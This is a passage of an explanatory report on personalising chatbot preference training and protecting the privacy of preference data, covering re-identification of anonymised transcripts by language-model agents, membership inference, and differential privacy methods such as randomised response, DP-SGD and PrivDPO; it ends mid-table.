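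1. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers. It learns to give similar numbers to two partly hidden copies of the same trajectory, which requires no human answers.
2. For each anonymous comparison, the developer subtracts the rejected trajectory's numbers from those of the chosen one.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique, finds the few directions along which these differences vary most.
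4. A new user answers some comparisons. Each direction gets a weight according to how well it predicts those answers by itself.
5. Reinforcement learning trains the vehicle or robot to maximise the resulting reward.

The new user's answers still have to be linked to one another. Only the crowd stays anonymous.

P3L is consistent with the impossibility results for anonymous answers because those results concern how strongly a population prefers one option on average, while P3L needs to find only the directions in which options differ. The new user's answers then show which directions matter. If someone in the crowd had chosen the other trajectory, the difference would have pointed the opposite way along the same line, and PCA treats the two alike apart from a correction for the average. The directions therefore depend mostly on which trajectories the developer asked people to compare, and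 very little on the crowd's answers. This helps privacy, but PCA may pick out a difference that nobody cares about.

A second version of P3L uses annotators' identities in the first step. It trains the network to give similar numbers to trajectories that the same person chose, so people's answers shape the directions much more. Both versions predicted new users' choices better than VPL did, although VPL also used identities:

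| Simulated task | Answers from each new user | P3L without identities | P3L with identities | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 | 79% | 85% | 67% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 60 | 94% | 93% | 52% |
| Moving a humanoid robot | 250 | 78% | 88% | 75% |
| Kitchen robot, two possible jobs | 15 | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| Kitchen robot, three possible jobs | 90 | 83% | 84% | 51% |
| Kitchen robot, four possible jobs | 180 | 72% | 78% | 52% |

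Predicting choices was much easier than producing the behaviour users wanted. In the kitchen simulation, each user wanted the robot to do one job, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle. With two possible jobs, the robot succeeded 33% of the time without user identities and 83% with them. With four, the figures were 5% and 66%. The two versions also summarise trajectories differently, so identities may not explain the whole gap.

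Some of these tasks needed far more answers than the chatbot methods did, even though every simulated user wanted only one thing. On the reaching task, accuracy reached around 90% with fewer than the 60 answers used in the main test. But P3L does not yet show that a chatbot could learn its directions from an anonymous crowd and then adapt well to one person.

### Where a few weights are not enough

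Weights can describe a user only along the directions the model already has. If those are length and formality, a user who wants replies that mention their faith will seem to choose at random between replies of the same length and formality, even after giving a hundred more answers.

Rare tastes are the most likely to be lost when a method keeps only the few directions along which people's preferences vary most. Something that matters to 1% of people adds only a hundredth as much variation as it would if it mattered that much to everyone. Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement on PRISM beyond six directions, but they measured average performance, which would barely change if they added a direction that matters to one person in 100.

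Asking better questions doesn't necessarily solve this. Ding and colleagues prove that if a developer buys whichever answers make its data most accurate on average, the data can represent one group very badly, even when the same budget could have met every group's needs.

Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on users whose goals were absent from its training data. The version without identities predicted 94% of choices on the reaching task after 30 answers. But reaching for a new spot can combine familiar movements, whereas no combination of length and formality produces a religious reply. In their driving test, a user who cared only about avoiding collisions did worse under both versions of P3L than under a single model shared by everyone. The researchers suspect the recorded drives included too little variety in cautious driving.

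Fixed weights also work poorly for people whose preferences depend on circumstances. Someone who likes brief answers at work and long ones when a child is ill could end up with a length weight near zero, which is wrong in both cases. PReF scores each reply together with its prompt, so its directions can capture a pattern that many people share, but not a change that depends on something outside the prompt, such as whether the user is in a hurry. Wu and Bodhwani note that repeated observations can help separate lasting preferences from temporary ones, but this requires a longer record of the person.

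Other needs depend on facts that an AI can't learn from a person's taste in replies, such as whether someone asking for a high-protein diet has kidney disease, or whether someone asking how to invest is deep in debt. Singh and colleagues ran into a mild form of this problem with their simulated users. A user whose description didn't mention diet might prefer vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. The researchers had a language model add details to the descriptions until the choices were consistent.

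A chatbot can't invent such details for a real person, so it has to ask. But it needs only the facts that are relevant to the question, and it doesn't have to keep them. The person with kidney disease can mention it when asking about protein and leave it out when asking for help with a cover letter.

### What the weights reveal

A person's weight on a direction that separates religious replies from secular ones comes close to recording their religion, while a weight on reply length reveals little about them.

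The developer may not realise what it is storing. Many sets of directions fit the same choices equally well, so a preference for religious replies could be spread across several weights with no obvious meaning. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 label their directions from the replies that scored highest and lowest on each. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal", but the researchers had built that trait into their simulated users. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a direction can predict choices well without corresponding to a stable value or a social group, so a developer could also read religion into a weight that reflects something else.

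There is little direct evidence about what a few choices reveal about a person. In an extension of FSPO, the model first writes a description of the user from their choices, then uses it to answer. This raised the win rate with simulated users from 83% to 90%, almost the same as when the model had the user's true description. In one example, the user was a 53-year-old woman in North America who wrote a travel blog. The model described the user as a nature lover who valued human connection more than possessions, but didn't identify her age, sex, location or work. A person's outlook can be sensitive too, and one example doesn't show what other people's choices would reveal.

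The number of answers limits how much the weights can reveal. If everyone answers the same 15 two-choice questions, there are 2^15, or 32,768, possible sets of answers. In a service with 100 million users, an average of about 3,000 people would share each set. Far fewer would share an unusual set, so people with rare tastes would be the easiest to identify.

### Who holds the weights, and who sets the limits

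The methods differ in what a company has to keep about a user. FSPO needs the user's choices every time the model writes a reply. PReF needs only the weights once it has estimated them, so the company could delete the user's answers. The weights could even stay on the user's device if the company generated several replies and the device picked the one with the highest reward, though the company would still receive the prompt.

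Weights could also be easier to correct than a long history. A user who saw that the chatbot had wrongly recorded a dislike of long replies could move a slider to correct it. This would work only for directions whose meaning people recognise.

Control over the weights doesn't settle which behaviours a user should be able to get from the model. Singh and colleagues warn that personalisation could create echo chambers or amplify harmful views, and they kept moral and political questions out of their main experiments. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes three tiers of control. Governments would set restrictions that apply to every model, companies could add their own, and users could adapt the model within those bounds.

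In a model built on shared directions, a developer could apply such bounds by letting users adjust some directions and fixing others. For example, length and formality could vary while factual accuracy stayed the same for everybody. The developer would not need to estimate anyone's weight on a fixed direction, so limiting personalisation could also limit what the developer learns about users. But if it fixed the direction that separates religious replies from secular ones, it would know less about the bereaved believer and could no longer offer the spiritual reply that person wanted.

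## Why removing names does not make answers anonymous

A yes-or-no fact that splits people evenly carries one bit of information and halves the number of people a record could belong to. Thirty-three such facts, each independent of the others, have 2^33 or about 8.6 billion possible combinations, which is more than the world's 8 billion people. For a city of a million, 20 facts are enough to have more combinations than people. A developer that deletes the names from its preference data but keeps each person's answers linked together may therefore still hold records that fit only one person.

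People can share the same set of answers even when there are more possible sets than people. If answers were random, only about 39% of the world's population would have a unique set of 33 answers, because some sets would go to several people and others to nobody. With 40 answers, more than 99% of people would have a unique set.

Real answers are also correlated, so it takes more of them to identify someone. Suppose 90% of the people who prefer the spiritual reply also prefer a cautious answer about abortion, and only 10% of everyone else does. The first answer then usually predicts the second, which adds only about 0.47 bits on average. If every later answer added that little, it would take about 70 answers to reach 33 bits. But a person who prefers the spiritual reply and rejects the cautious answer reveals 3.3 bits with the second choice, so people with unusual combinations of views can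 be identified from fewer answers.

Rarer facts about a person do more to identify them. *33 bits nonsense* (2011), a sceptical post from the technology think tank ITIF, compares Paris, Texas, with 26,000 residents, to Paris, France, with 11.8 million. Knowing that someone lives in the French city provides about 9 bits of identifying information, compared with about 18 for the Texan one.

### From a unique record to a name

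*Uniquely Me!* (Hayes, 2014) explains computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's well-known finding that gender, postcode and date of birth together identify many Americans. If people were spread evenly, each postcode would have 5,000 men and 36,500 possible birth dates, and 87% of the men would share their birth date with no other man in their postcode. An estimate from census data is lower, at a little over 60%, because people cluster in large postcodes and age groups.

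Even without a name, a unique record can be identified by matching it to a source that includes names. Sweeney found a former Massachusetts governor's hospital records by comparing them with voter lists. Critics object that such lists are incomplete, so a record might belong to someone who isn't listed. In a later test, Sweeney and two colleagues matched the genetic files of 130 out of 579 volunteers to voters, and at least 121 of the names were right.

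Scientific American's *“Anonymous” Data Won’t Protect Your Identity* describes a statistical model that estimates the chance of connecting a nameless entry to its owner. The model's developers found that the connection was easy to make even with incomplete data. This finding weakens another objection, that a small sample protects its members because an outsider can't be sure that a particular person took part.

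In the 2000s, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that film ratings, like birth dates, could identify people, by matching nameless Netflix ratings to public reviews. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) add in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* that blurring a few details no longer protects anonymity once a dataset holds hundreds of observations about each person. Scores for chatbot replies resemble film ratings, but few people publish them under their own names, so an outsider has less to match them with. The text people write alongside their scores is a bigger risk.

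### What free text adds

Suppose one person in 2,000 is a midwife, and somebody writes, "I'm a midwife in Paris, Texas." That sentence gives about 29 bits of identifying information, which narrows the writer down to one of roughly 13 people. A remark about having twins could then identify her. It would take dozens of questions on a questionnaire to get as much information.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the risk grows. They split the comments of Reddit users who discussed films in several communities into two nameless profiles per user, then had language models try to match them. With 90% of the proposed matches correct, the models correctly matched 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those with ten or more.

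### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews that Claude conducted about AI at work (Anthropic, 2025). The participants were 1,000 people from a wide range of jobs, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. Anthropic recruited them through crowdwork platforms and obtained their consent to release the transcripts. Each interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes. These interviews were separate from Anthropic's 80,508 interviews with Claude users. The transcripts contained no names, and Anthropic had redacted some other details.

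The interviewer asked the scientists to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 24 scientist transcripts that mentioned at least one publication. Using language models that could search the web, Li linked six of the transcripts to specific published works. Some of these were theses, which have one author and so identified the interviewee. For works with several authors, the match narrowed the candidates to a small group. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

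Li checked seven matches by hand and rejected one because the project seemed not to have been published yet. The other six agreed with the interviews on methods, results, timelines and the make-up of the research team. But no participant confirmed a match, so even these six are judgements.

Being identified could hurt some of these people. Li found participants who doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that their employer or a journal might forbid. The interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you".

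Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, asking it to withdraw the transcripts, at least temporarily, and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

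On the control view of privacy, this defence works only if the participants understood what they were agreeing to. The advice was difficult to follow, because a scientist can hardly describe a project from start to finish without identifying it. Under contextual integrity, the interviewer's assurance also matters because it created an expectation about where the information would go.

### Later attempts on the same transcripts

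Lermen and colleagues tested their system on transcripts of 33 scientists talking about their past research. It named 11 of them and gave no name for the other 22. The researchers judged nine names correct and found that the other two conflicted with the transcripts. They acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of their study or Li's.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. Because the models' answers varied between runs, they counted a match only if it passed repeated checks, which generally meant the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews, with a higher rate among scientists than in the general workforce group. Some of these matches could still be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake across runs.

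*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) also covered all 1,250 transcripts and counted 53, including cases that pointed to a small set of people, such as a paper's authors.

By these counts, more than 95% of participants were not identified, so removing names gave some protection against these attempts. The protection was weakest for people whose work leaves public records. It may shrink as models improve and as the scientists publish more of their papers.

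### Tests with known identities

Lermen and colleagues tested their system on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities they could check, because the users had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the system named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly. These users had never tried to hide their identities, so they were probably easier to identify than most people with anonymous accounts.

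Wen and Li had a language model write 822 artificial interviews using facts about real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. Human judges could not tell these interviews from Anthropic's real ones. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Three models identified between 15% and 28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Professors were the easiest to identify and actors the hardest, perhaps because a large cast shares a film credit while a research record points to one person.

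The researchers then tested ways of editing the text, using 143 interviews in which at least one model had already succeeded.

| Change to the interviews | Average success rate across 12 set-ups |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Masking names of people, places and organisations | 62% |
| Masking names, then paraphrasing | 46% |
| Removing phrases that a trained model flagged as identifying | 35% |
| Replacing identifying details with false ones | 34% |

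After masking alone, at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of these interviews. The software masks names, but ordinary descriptions of a person's role, a project and how long it took often give them away. Inventing false details hid identities better, but it attributes things to people that they didn't say and can mislead anyone reading the interviews to find out what people want. Since all 822 people had publicised themselves, the percentages don't estimate the risk to the general public.

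### What a trained model can reveal

A developer can keep its preference data secret and still expose some of it by releasing a model trained on it. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set. It works because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than similar examples that weren't in the training set.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, tested whether they could tell which preference data a model had been trained on. They measured the chance that their test would rank a random training record above a random one from outside the training set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the open model Mistral-7B, trained on answers to programming questions, the test scored 0.93 after DPO but only 0.52 after PPO, the algorithm most often used for the reinforcement learning step in RLHF.

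With PPO, the chatbot is trained on the reward model's scores rather than directly on the comparisons, which probably explains the gap. The extra step doesn't seem to have reduced quality here, since the PPO model's replies also earned the higher average reward. A company that also released the reward model would be publishing a model trained directly on the comparisons.

The risk depends on the task. When the same model, Mistral-7B, learned to write positive film reviews, the test scored only 0.56 after DPO, because the task is easy and the model could learn it without relying much on individual examples. Feng and colleagues also assume that the attacker has a copy of the model from before preference training, which is realistic for open models but not for most commercial chatbots. Their theory implies that smaller datasets, such as answers from a panel of a few hundred people, are at greater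 risk.

Membership inference can only confirm that a dataset contains a record the attacker already has, including the prompt and both replies. But if the dataset was collected from abuse survivors, confirming that someone's words are in it would be harmful by itself. Jiang and colleagues describe a more revealing attack for when the text is public but the choice is secret. The attacker uses the trained model to guess which reply the person preferred, then compares the accuracy of those guesses with that of a model not trained on the choices, because anyone could guess some preferences from the text alone.

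*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that training on artificial comparisons generated with a formal differential privacy guarantee brought membership inference close to guessing. Applying such a guarantee to ordinary fine-tuning did not reduce the leak enough.

Average answers can reveal information too. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained a language model on average answers from different regions in the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about subjects such as religion, politics and gender. They then used the model to work out which region a given record came from. They report a high chance of success, but show it only as a curve. The attack reveals something about a group and doesn't identify anyone. It works partly because regions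 differ, which a developer would want such a model to learn. Still, placing a nameless record in a region of 80 million people supplies between six and seven of the 33 bits.

### The reasons people give are what identify them

Deliberation and interviews are useful because they bring out people's reasons. A developer learns more from a nurse who explains why AI shouldn't read scans unsupervised than from the nurse's vote. But if the reason is that a machine missed a rare cancer in the nurse's child, the explanation may identify the family even without the nurse's name.

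Good interviewing makes people easier to identify. Li found that several scientists gave away their projects gradually, as follow-up questions drew out more detail. Anthropic's larger study used the same kind of questions to bring out people's deeper hopes.

But some identifying details add little. In Wen and Li's artificial interviews, the first answer, where people described their work, contained almost half of the personal facts that came up. An interviewer interested in people's hopes for AI could often ask for a broad field instead of a specific project. The developer could also store the reasons separately from the votes. People drafting an AI's principles need to read the reasons, but a reward model can learn from the votes alone. Separate storage wouldn't protect someone whose story identifies them, but it would stop a reader from using the story to link their name to all their other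 answers.

### Restricted access, summaries and consent

If fewer people can see the data, fewer could try to identify someone in it. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for researchers at Stanford and Oxford, each covering about 250,000 Claude conversations, after its legal and privacy teams reviewed the set-ups. If outsiders receive only summaries, they have much less information to match to a person, but they also can't check whether the summary is fair or go back to an unusual case. The company still holds every conversation. Narayanan and Shmatikov see removing names as useful mainly in this setting, where it can "keep honest people honest" alongside access controls and audits.

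Anthropic's terms for interviews with Claude users now allow wider sharing. For sessions in December 2025, Anthropic said that only staff with a need to know could see the data, and that it would keep the data for up to five years. For sessions from 23 March 2026, Anthropic may publish responses without names and share data with selected outside researchers or journalists, "consistent with the choices you make during a session, where applicable". The shareable data includes associated account data and timestamps as well as the answers.

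The choices improve on a single agreement to release everything, provided people have a real option to refuse. But the revised terms allow Anthropic to combine interviews with summaries of how people use Claude, and to analyse one person's answers across several studies. Each link helps researchers understand changes of mind, but also adds information that could identify the person. Anthropic's supplementary privacy policy also allows it to train models on interview data, and lists scientific research and legitimate interests as legal grounds alongside consent.

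People can't make an informed choice about publishing a transcript without knowing whether it identifies them, and few can judge that for themselves. Lermen and colleagues suggest that researchers test whether language models can identify people in a dataset before releasing it. A developer could run that test on each transcript and show participants the result before asking for permission to publish. This would also put the burden of proof on whoever holds the data, where Narayanan and Shmatikov think it belongs. The result wouldn't stay reliable for long, though, because a scientist whom no model can identify today may be easy to identify once their paper is published, and by then other people will have copies of the transcript.

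## Differential privacy: adding noise to preference data

Removing names doesn't protect people when an attacker knows something the developer didn't expect. With differential privacy, the developer doesn't have to guess what attackers know. The developer adds random noise somewhere between people's answers and the trained model, enough that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Someone who studies the model then learns almost the same things whether a particular person preferred the spiritual reply or the secular one.

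### What epsilon limits

Suppose two datasets, D and D′, are identical except for one record. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as one that computes a total or trains a model. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter epsilon (ε) if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) in S)

When ε is 0, the record has no effect on the output, so the developer learns nothing from it. Many practical methods satisfy a looser version that adds a tiny number, δ, to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures.

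Jiang and colleagues express the guarantee in terms of an attacker's odds that a person preferred the spiritual reply. Whatever those odds were beforehand, seeing the output can multiply or divide them by at most exp(ε).

| ε | Odds rise by a factor of at most | A 50% belief rises to at most | A 10% belief rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 15% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 69% |
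| 9 | 8,100 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn far less. But at ε = 9 the guarantee itself rules out almost nothing.

### Flipping answers at random

The simplest method is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 to get honest answers to awkward survey questions. When a person chooses between two replies, their device reports the true choice with probability exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 1) and the opposite choice otherwise. At ε = 1 it reports the truth 73% of the time, so no one can be sure from a single report which reply the person prefers.

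The developer can correct the total because it knows how often the devices flip answers. Suppose 70% of people prefer the spiritual reply. At ε = 1, about 59.2% of reports will favour it. The developer subtracts the 26.9% that would appear even if nobody preferred it. Dividing the remainder by 46.2%, the difference between the chances of keeping and flipping an answer, gives 70%.

Dividing by 46.2% also magnifies random error. For an evenly split question, keeping the same precision requires a sample larger by a factor of

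((exp(ε) + 1) / (exp(ε) − 1))²

The sample must be about 1.2 times as large at ε = 3, 4.7 times at ε = 1 and 17 times at ε = 0.5 to keep the same margin of error. A survey of 1,000 people with a margin of error of 3.1 points would need about 4,700 people at ε = 1. With only 1,000 people, the margin would grow to 6.7 points. Questions with lopsided answers need a larger increase in sample size, so rare views need the largest.

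The same factor appears when a developer trains a chatbot on flipped answers, as Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) show in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*. Their method builds the flips into the reward model's predictions. If the reward model estimates that 98% of people prefer a reply, it expects about 72% of reports to favour that reply at ε = 1, and training adjusts the scores to fit the reports on that basis. With n comparisons, the chatbot's shortfall from the best achievable performance shrinks in proportion to

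1 / ((exp(ε) − 1)² × n)

Wu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so under their assumptions no method that adds noise to each answer before collection can improve on this rate.

### Who adds the noise

A collector whom people trust with their true answers can add much less noise. Changing one person's answer changes the total by only one, so the collector can add noise of about that size to the total instead of altering individual answers. With 1,000 answers and ε = 1, the standard method typically adds an error of 1.4 people, or 0.14 percentage points. Randomised response adds about 3 points, over 20 times as much, because it has to hide every answer separately.

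The disadvantage is that the collector holds everyone's true answers. The guarantee covers only what the collector publishes, so it doesn't protect people from the collector's staff or from someone who steals the original data. Wu and colleagues studied noise added before collection because some people may be unwilling, or legally unable, to share their raw feedback.

### One label, one record or one person

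A value of ε means little unless the reader knows what counts as one record. The narrowest protection covers only the label, meaning which of two replies a person preferred, and treats the prompt and replies as public. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who tells a chatbot about being diagnosed with early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing drugs. Hiding which reply the engineer preferred would do little to protect them, so Cho and Sun protect the whole record, including the prompt and both replies.

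A privacy guarantee for each record may not be enough to protect someone who contributes many records. If a person gives 20 answers, each with a guarantee of ε = 1, the guarantees can add up to ε = 20, which would allow an attacker's odds to rise by a factor of 485 million. Suppose all 20 true answers reflect the person's religion, and a device randomly decides whether to flip each one, separately and with ε = 1. An attacker who sees all 20 reports and guesses the religion that most of them suggest will be right about 98% of the time.

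To keep the total at 1, the developer could give each of the 20 answers an ε of 0.05. The device would then flip nearly 49% of them, and the developer would need about 1,600 of these reports to match the precision of one true answer. The developer would learn less about an average from all 20 reports than from a single answer at ε = 1.

This matters to a developer choosing a fair default, who needs answers linked by person. In the split population described earlier, where one third strongly prefer reply A and two thirds mildly prefer B, people give the same answer twice about 73% of the time, compared with 50% in a population with no preferences. With true answers, about 18 people bring the 95% margin of error down to the size of that gap, about 23 percentage points. If each person's device divides an ε of 1 between the two answers, the 73% falls to 51.4%, and it takes about 4,900 people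 to bring the margin down to the remaining gap of about 1.4 points.

A trusted collector could avoid nearly all of this loss of accuracy by counting the people whose two answers matched and adding noise only to that count. The noise could be small because one person can change the count by only one.

### Adding noise during training

Training a model is harder to protect than computing a total, because each record can affect billions of parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD):

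1. For each record in a small batch, the developer computes a gradient, which describes how to change every parameter so that the model fits that record better.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit, the developer shrinks it to the limit, so that no record can have too much influence.
3. The developer averages the gradients and adds random noise to every parameter's entry, in proportion to the limit.
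4. The developer updates the model and moves on to the next batch, keeping account of the total ε.

DP-SGD protects the whole record, but the total noise grows with the number of parameters. Jiang and colleagues tried it with DPO on Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with about three billion parameters, using Anthropic's public dataset of 161,000 comparisons between replies. Even at ε = 16, where the guarantee is very weak, the model picked the preferred reply in only 55% of test comparisons, compared with about 64% after ordinary DPO. Training also took six times as long.

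### PrivDPO: noise along one line

In August 2026, Jiang and colleagues published PrivDPO, which protects only the label. It exploits how little a label changes the DPO gradient.

Suppose a person preferred the spiritual reply to the secular one, and the model currently gives that choice a probability of 70%. DPO changes the parameters to make the spiritual reply relatively more likely. The direction of this change depends on the model and the text, but not on which reply the person preferred. Its strength is proportional to ψ, the model's probability for the other choice, which is 0.3 here.

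If the person had preferred the secular reply, DPO would push in the opposite direction with a strength of 0.7. Flipping the label therefore moves the gradient along a single line, from +0.3 to −0.7. These two values are always 1 apart, whatever the model predicts. Because the label changes the gradient only along this line, noise in any other direction would damage the model without hiding the label.

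PrivDPO replaces ψ with one of two values:

- ψ + 1/(exp(ε) − 1), with probability exp(ε)/(exp(ε) + 1);
- ψ − 1 − 1/(exp(ε) − 1), with probability 1/(exp(ε) + 1).

In the example, with ε at 1, this gives 0.88 with 73% probability and −1.28 with 27% probability. The average is 0.3, the correct strength, so the errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons. If the person had preferred the secular reply, PrivDPO would have used the same two values with the probabilities swapped. Seeing either value therefore changes an attacker's odds by a factor of 2.7, the most that ε = 1 allows.

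Editing gradients one at a time would be impractical because a single gradient for a model with 32 billion parameters is more than 100 gigabytes. PrivDPO gets the same result by multiplying each comparison's training loss, the quantity that training reduces, by a random weight. In the example, the weight is either 2.9 or −4.3. The multiplication adds almost no training time.

Developers often train a model on the preferred replies before starting DPO, which would reveal the labels. Jiang and colleagues instead train the model equally on both replies in each pair, so it learns the style of the data without learning anyone's preferences.

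### How well PrivDPO works

The table shows how often three open models gave the preferred reply the higher score on test comparisons from Anthropic's dataset. A model that had learned nothing would be right half the time.

| Model | Randomised response, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Randomised response, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 54.6% | 56.9% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 62.5% |
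| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 59.0% | 61.1% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

At ε = 1, PrivDPO came within three percentage points of ordinary DPO on all three models. It also worked on larger versions of Qwen2.5, where accuracy at ε = 0.5 was 63.2% with 7 billion parameters, 65.6% with 14 billion and 65.2% with 32 billion.

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare the replies the three smaller models wrote after training on each of three datasets. At ε = 0.5, the PrivDPO models beat models with no preference training 61% to 86% of the time. They beat models trained with ordinary DPO 40% to 50% of the time, so this level of privacy made replies noticeably worse in some cases and hardly worse in others. The added privacy also nearly eliminated the extra accuracy an attacker gained in guessing the training labels.

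The comparison with randomised response makes PrivDPO look more novel than it is. In that test, the developer trained on flipped labels without correcting for the flips. The standard correction multiplies the loss for the reported choice by the probability of keeping an answer, subtracts the loss for the opposite choice multiplied by the probability of flipping, and divides the result by the difference between the two probabilities. This gives exactly PrivDPO's two values, with the same probabilities. The improvement in the table therefore comes from correcting for the flips, and a developer could get it with labels that people's own devices had already flipped.

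Flipping labels before collection would also let a developer train on them repeatedly without weakening the guarantee, because further processing cannot reveal more about the original labels than the flipped ones already do. Jiang and colleagues made only one pass through the data with PrivDPO, which draws new noise each time it uses a comparison, so each further pass would add another ε.

### Adding noise only to the reward model

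The rule that further processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee also suggests a way to protect whole records. Cho and Sun add noise only when they train the reward model. Once that model satisfies differential privacy, the developer can use it to choose or improve a chatbot's replies without adding more noise.

They keep an existing language model fixed and train only a small final layer that turns its internal representation of a reply into a score. This layer has far fewer parameters than a chatbot, and the effect of any one record on it is naturally limited, so DP-SGD rarely has to shrink the gradients, which would distort what the model learns. To answer a prompt, the original language model writes several replies and the private reward model picks the one with the highest score.

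If a weighted sum of d features describes people's preferences, the loss in performance is at most about

d/n + d/(n² × ε²)

where n is the number of records, leaving out constants and logarithms. The left-hand term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the right-hand term is the cost of privacy. With 32,000 records and ε = 0.5, the privacy term is only 1/8,000 as large as the other. When noise goes on each answer before collection, by contrast, the developer needs several times as much data however large the dataset already is.

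In an experiment with 32,000 comparisons, a private reward model based on Google's Gemma-2B identified the preferred reply 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2, where the privacy guarantee is weaker. The gain was so small that Cho and Sun suspect the fixed language model was limiting accuracy. Two methods that added noise while training the chatbot itself scored 52% to 53%, but these scores are not directly comparable because they measure how often the chatbot gave the preferred reply a higher probability.

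The method is also limited to choosing among replies the language model has already written. Given a request for a company founder's phone number, the reward model picked an invented number from sets of two and four replies, and a refusal only from sets of eight or more. It also couldn't give a bereaved believer a spiritual reply if the language model hadn't written one.

### Private synthetic preference data

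Another option is to produce artificial comparisons that a developer can use in place of the real ones. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* presents a method called DPPrefSyn, which works in three steps:

1. The developer turns each real prompt and reply into a list of numbers and subtracts the numbers for the rejected reply from those for the preferred one. It compresses these differences and sorts them into clusters that reflect similar tastes, adding noise to both operations.
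2. For each cluster, it trains a small reward model with DP-SGD.
3. A language model writes several replies to each of a set of public prompts. The developer picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and has that cluster's reward model choose the best and worst replies. These two form an artificial comparison, unless their scores are too close.

The artificial data never includes anyone's real prompt, and the privacy guarantee covers all of each original record. The developer can use the data as often as it likes, with DPO, RLHF or another method, without weakening that guarantee. Clustering keeps some of the disagreement between people, but the method discards clusters with too few comparisons, which could remove rare tastes.

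With GPT-4o as the judge, Pythia-2.8B had a win rate of 56.5% on Anthropic's dataset after training on the artificial comparisons at ε = 2, compared with 37.0% after training on the real data. Noise cannot add information about what people prefer, so the improvement probably comes from the newly written replies and the selection of clear winners and losers. The higher win rate doesn't show that the artificial data represents people's preferences better than their own answers do.

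### Protecting everything one person said

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, make the guarantee cover all of one person's labels together. If each person gives m answers, randomised response has to use an ε of only ε/m for each. With n people and d features, the error in the reward model's parameters is then at most about

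d × √m / (√n × ε)

when m is large. Getting four times as many answers from each person doubles this error, although more data would normally reduce it.

Their alternative is a version of DP-SGD that first averages each person's gradients over all of that person's answers. Random variation shrinks as the developer averages over more answers, so people's averages move closer together. The method checks that most of the averages in a batch are close to one another, drops the outliers and adds noise in proportion to the remaining spread. The part of the error due to privacy is then at most about

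d × √d / (√m × n × ε)

Collecting four times as many answers from each person now halves the error. Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error of methods of this kind. The privacy term in that limit is smaller by a factor of d, so a better method may be possible.

The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with 1,800 users who each contributed 50 comparisons. At ε = 3, summaries from this and every other private method they tried lost more often than not to those of a model with no preference training. At ε = 8, the 2-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 39% to 63%. But at that setting an attacker's odds could rise by a factor of almost 3,000, which is a weak privacy guarantee. Like PrivDPO, the method treats prompts as public.

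The theory also assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences and that disagreements are noise. If people's preferences really differ, their averages will not converge however many questions they answer, and the method will treat some people as outliers.

### Training on the World Values Survey

Qi and colleagues compared three ways of adding noise when training language models on answers to the World Values Survey. For each of 94 survey questions, they used the median answer from a group of respondents as the correct label. A language model reworded every question 20 times, which gave 1,500 training records and 380 test records.

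Randomised response sometimes replaced a record's median with one of the other possible answers. The exponential mechanism picked an answer at random, strongly favouring those that more respondents had given, instead of using the median. DP-SGD added noise during training instead of changing the labels. The table shows the lowest error that each method reached with the model Qwen3.5-9B, as a fraction of the answer scale.

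| Method | Lowest average error | ε at that error |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.092 | none |
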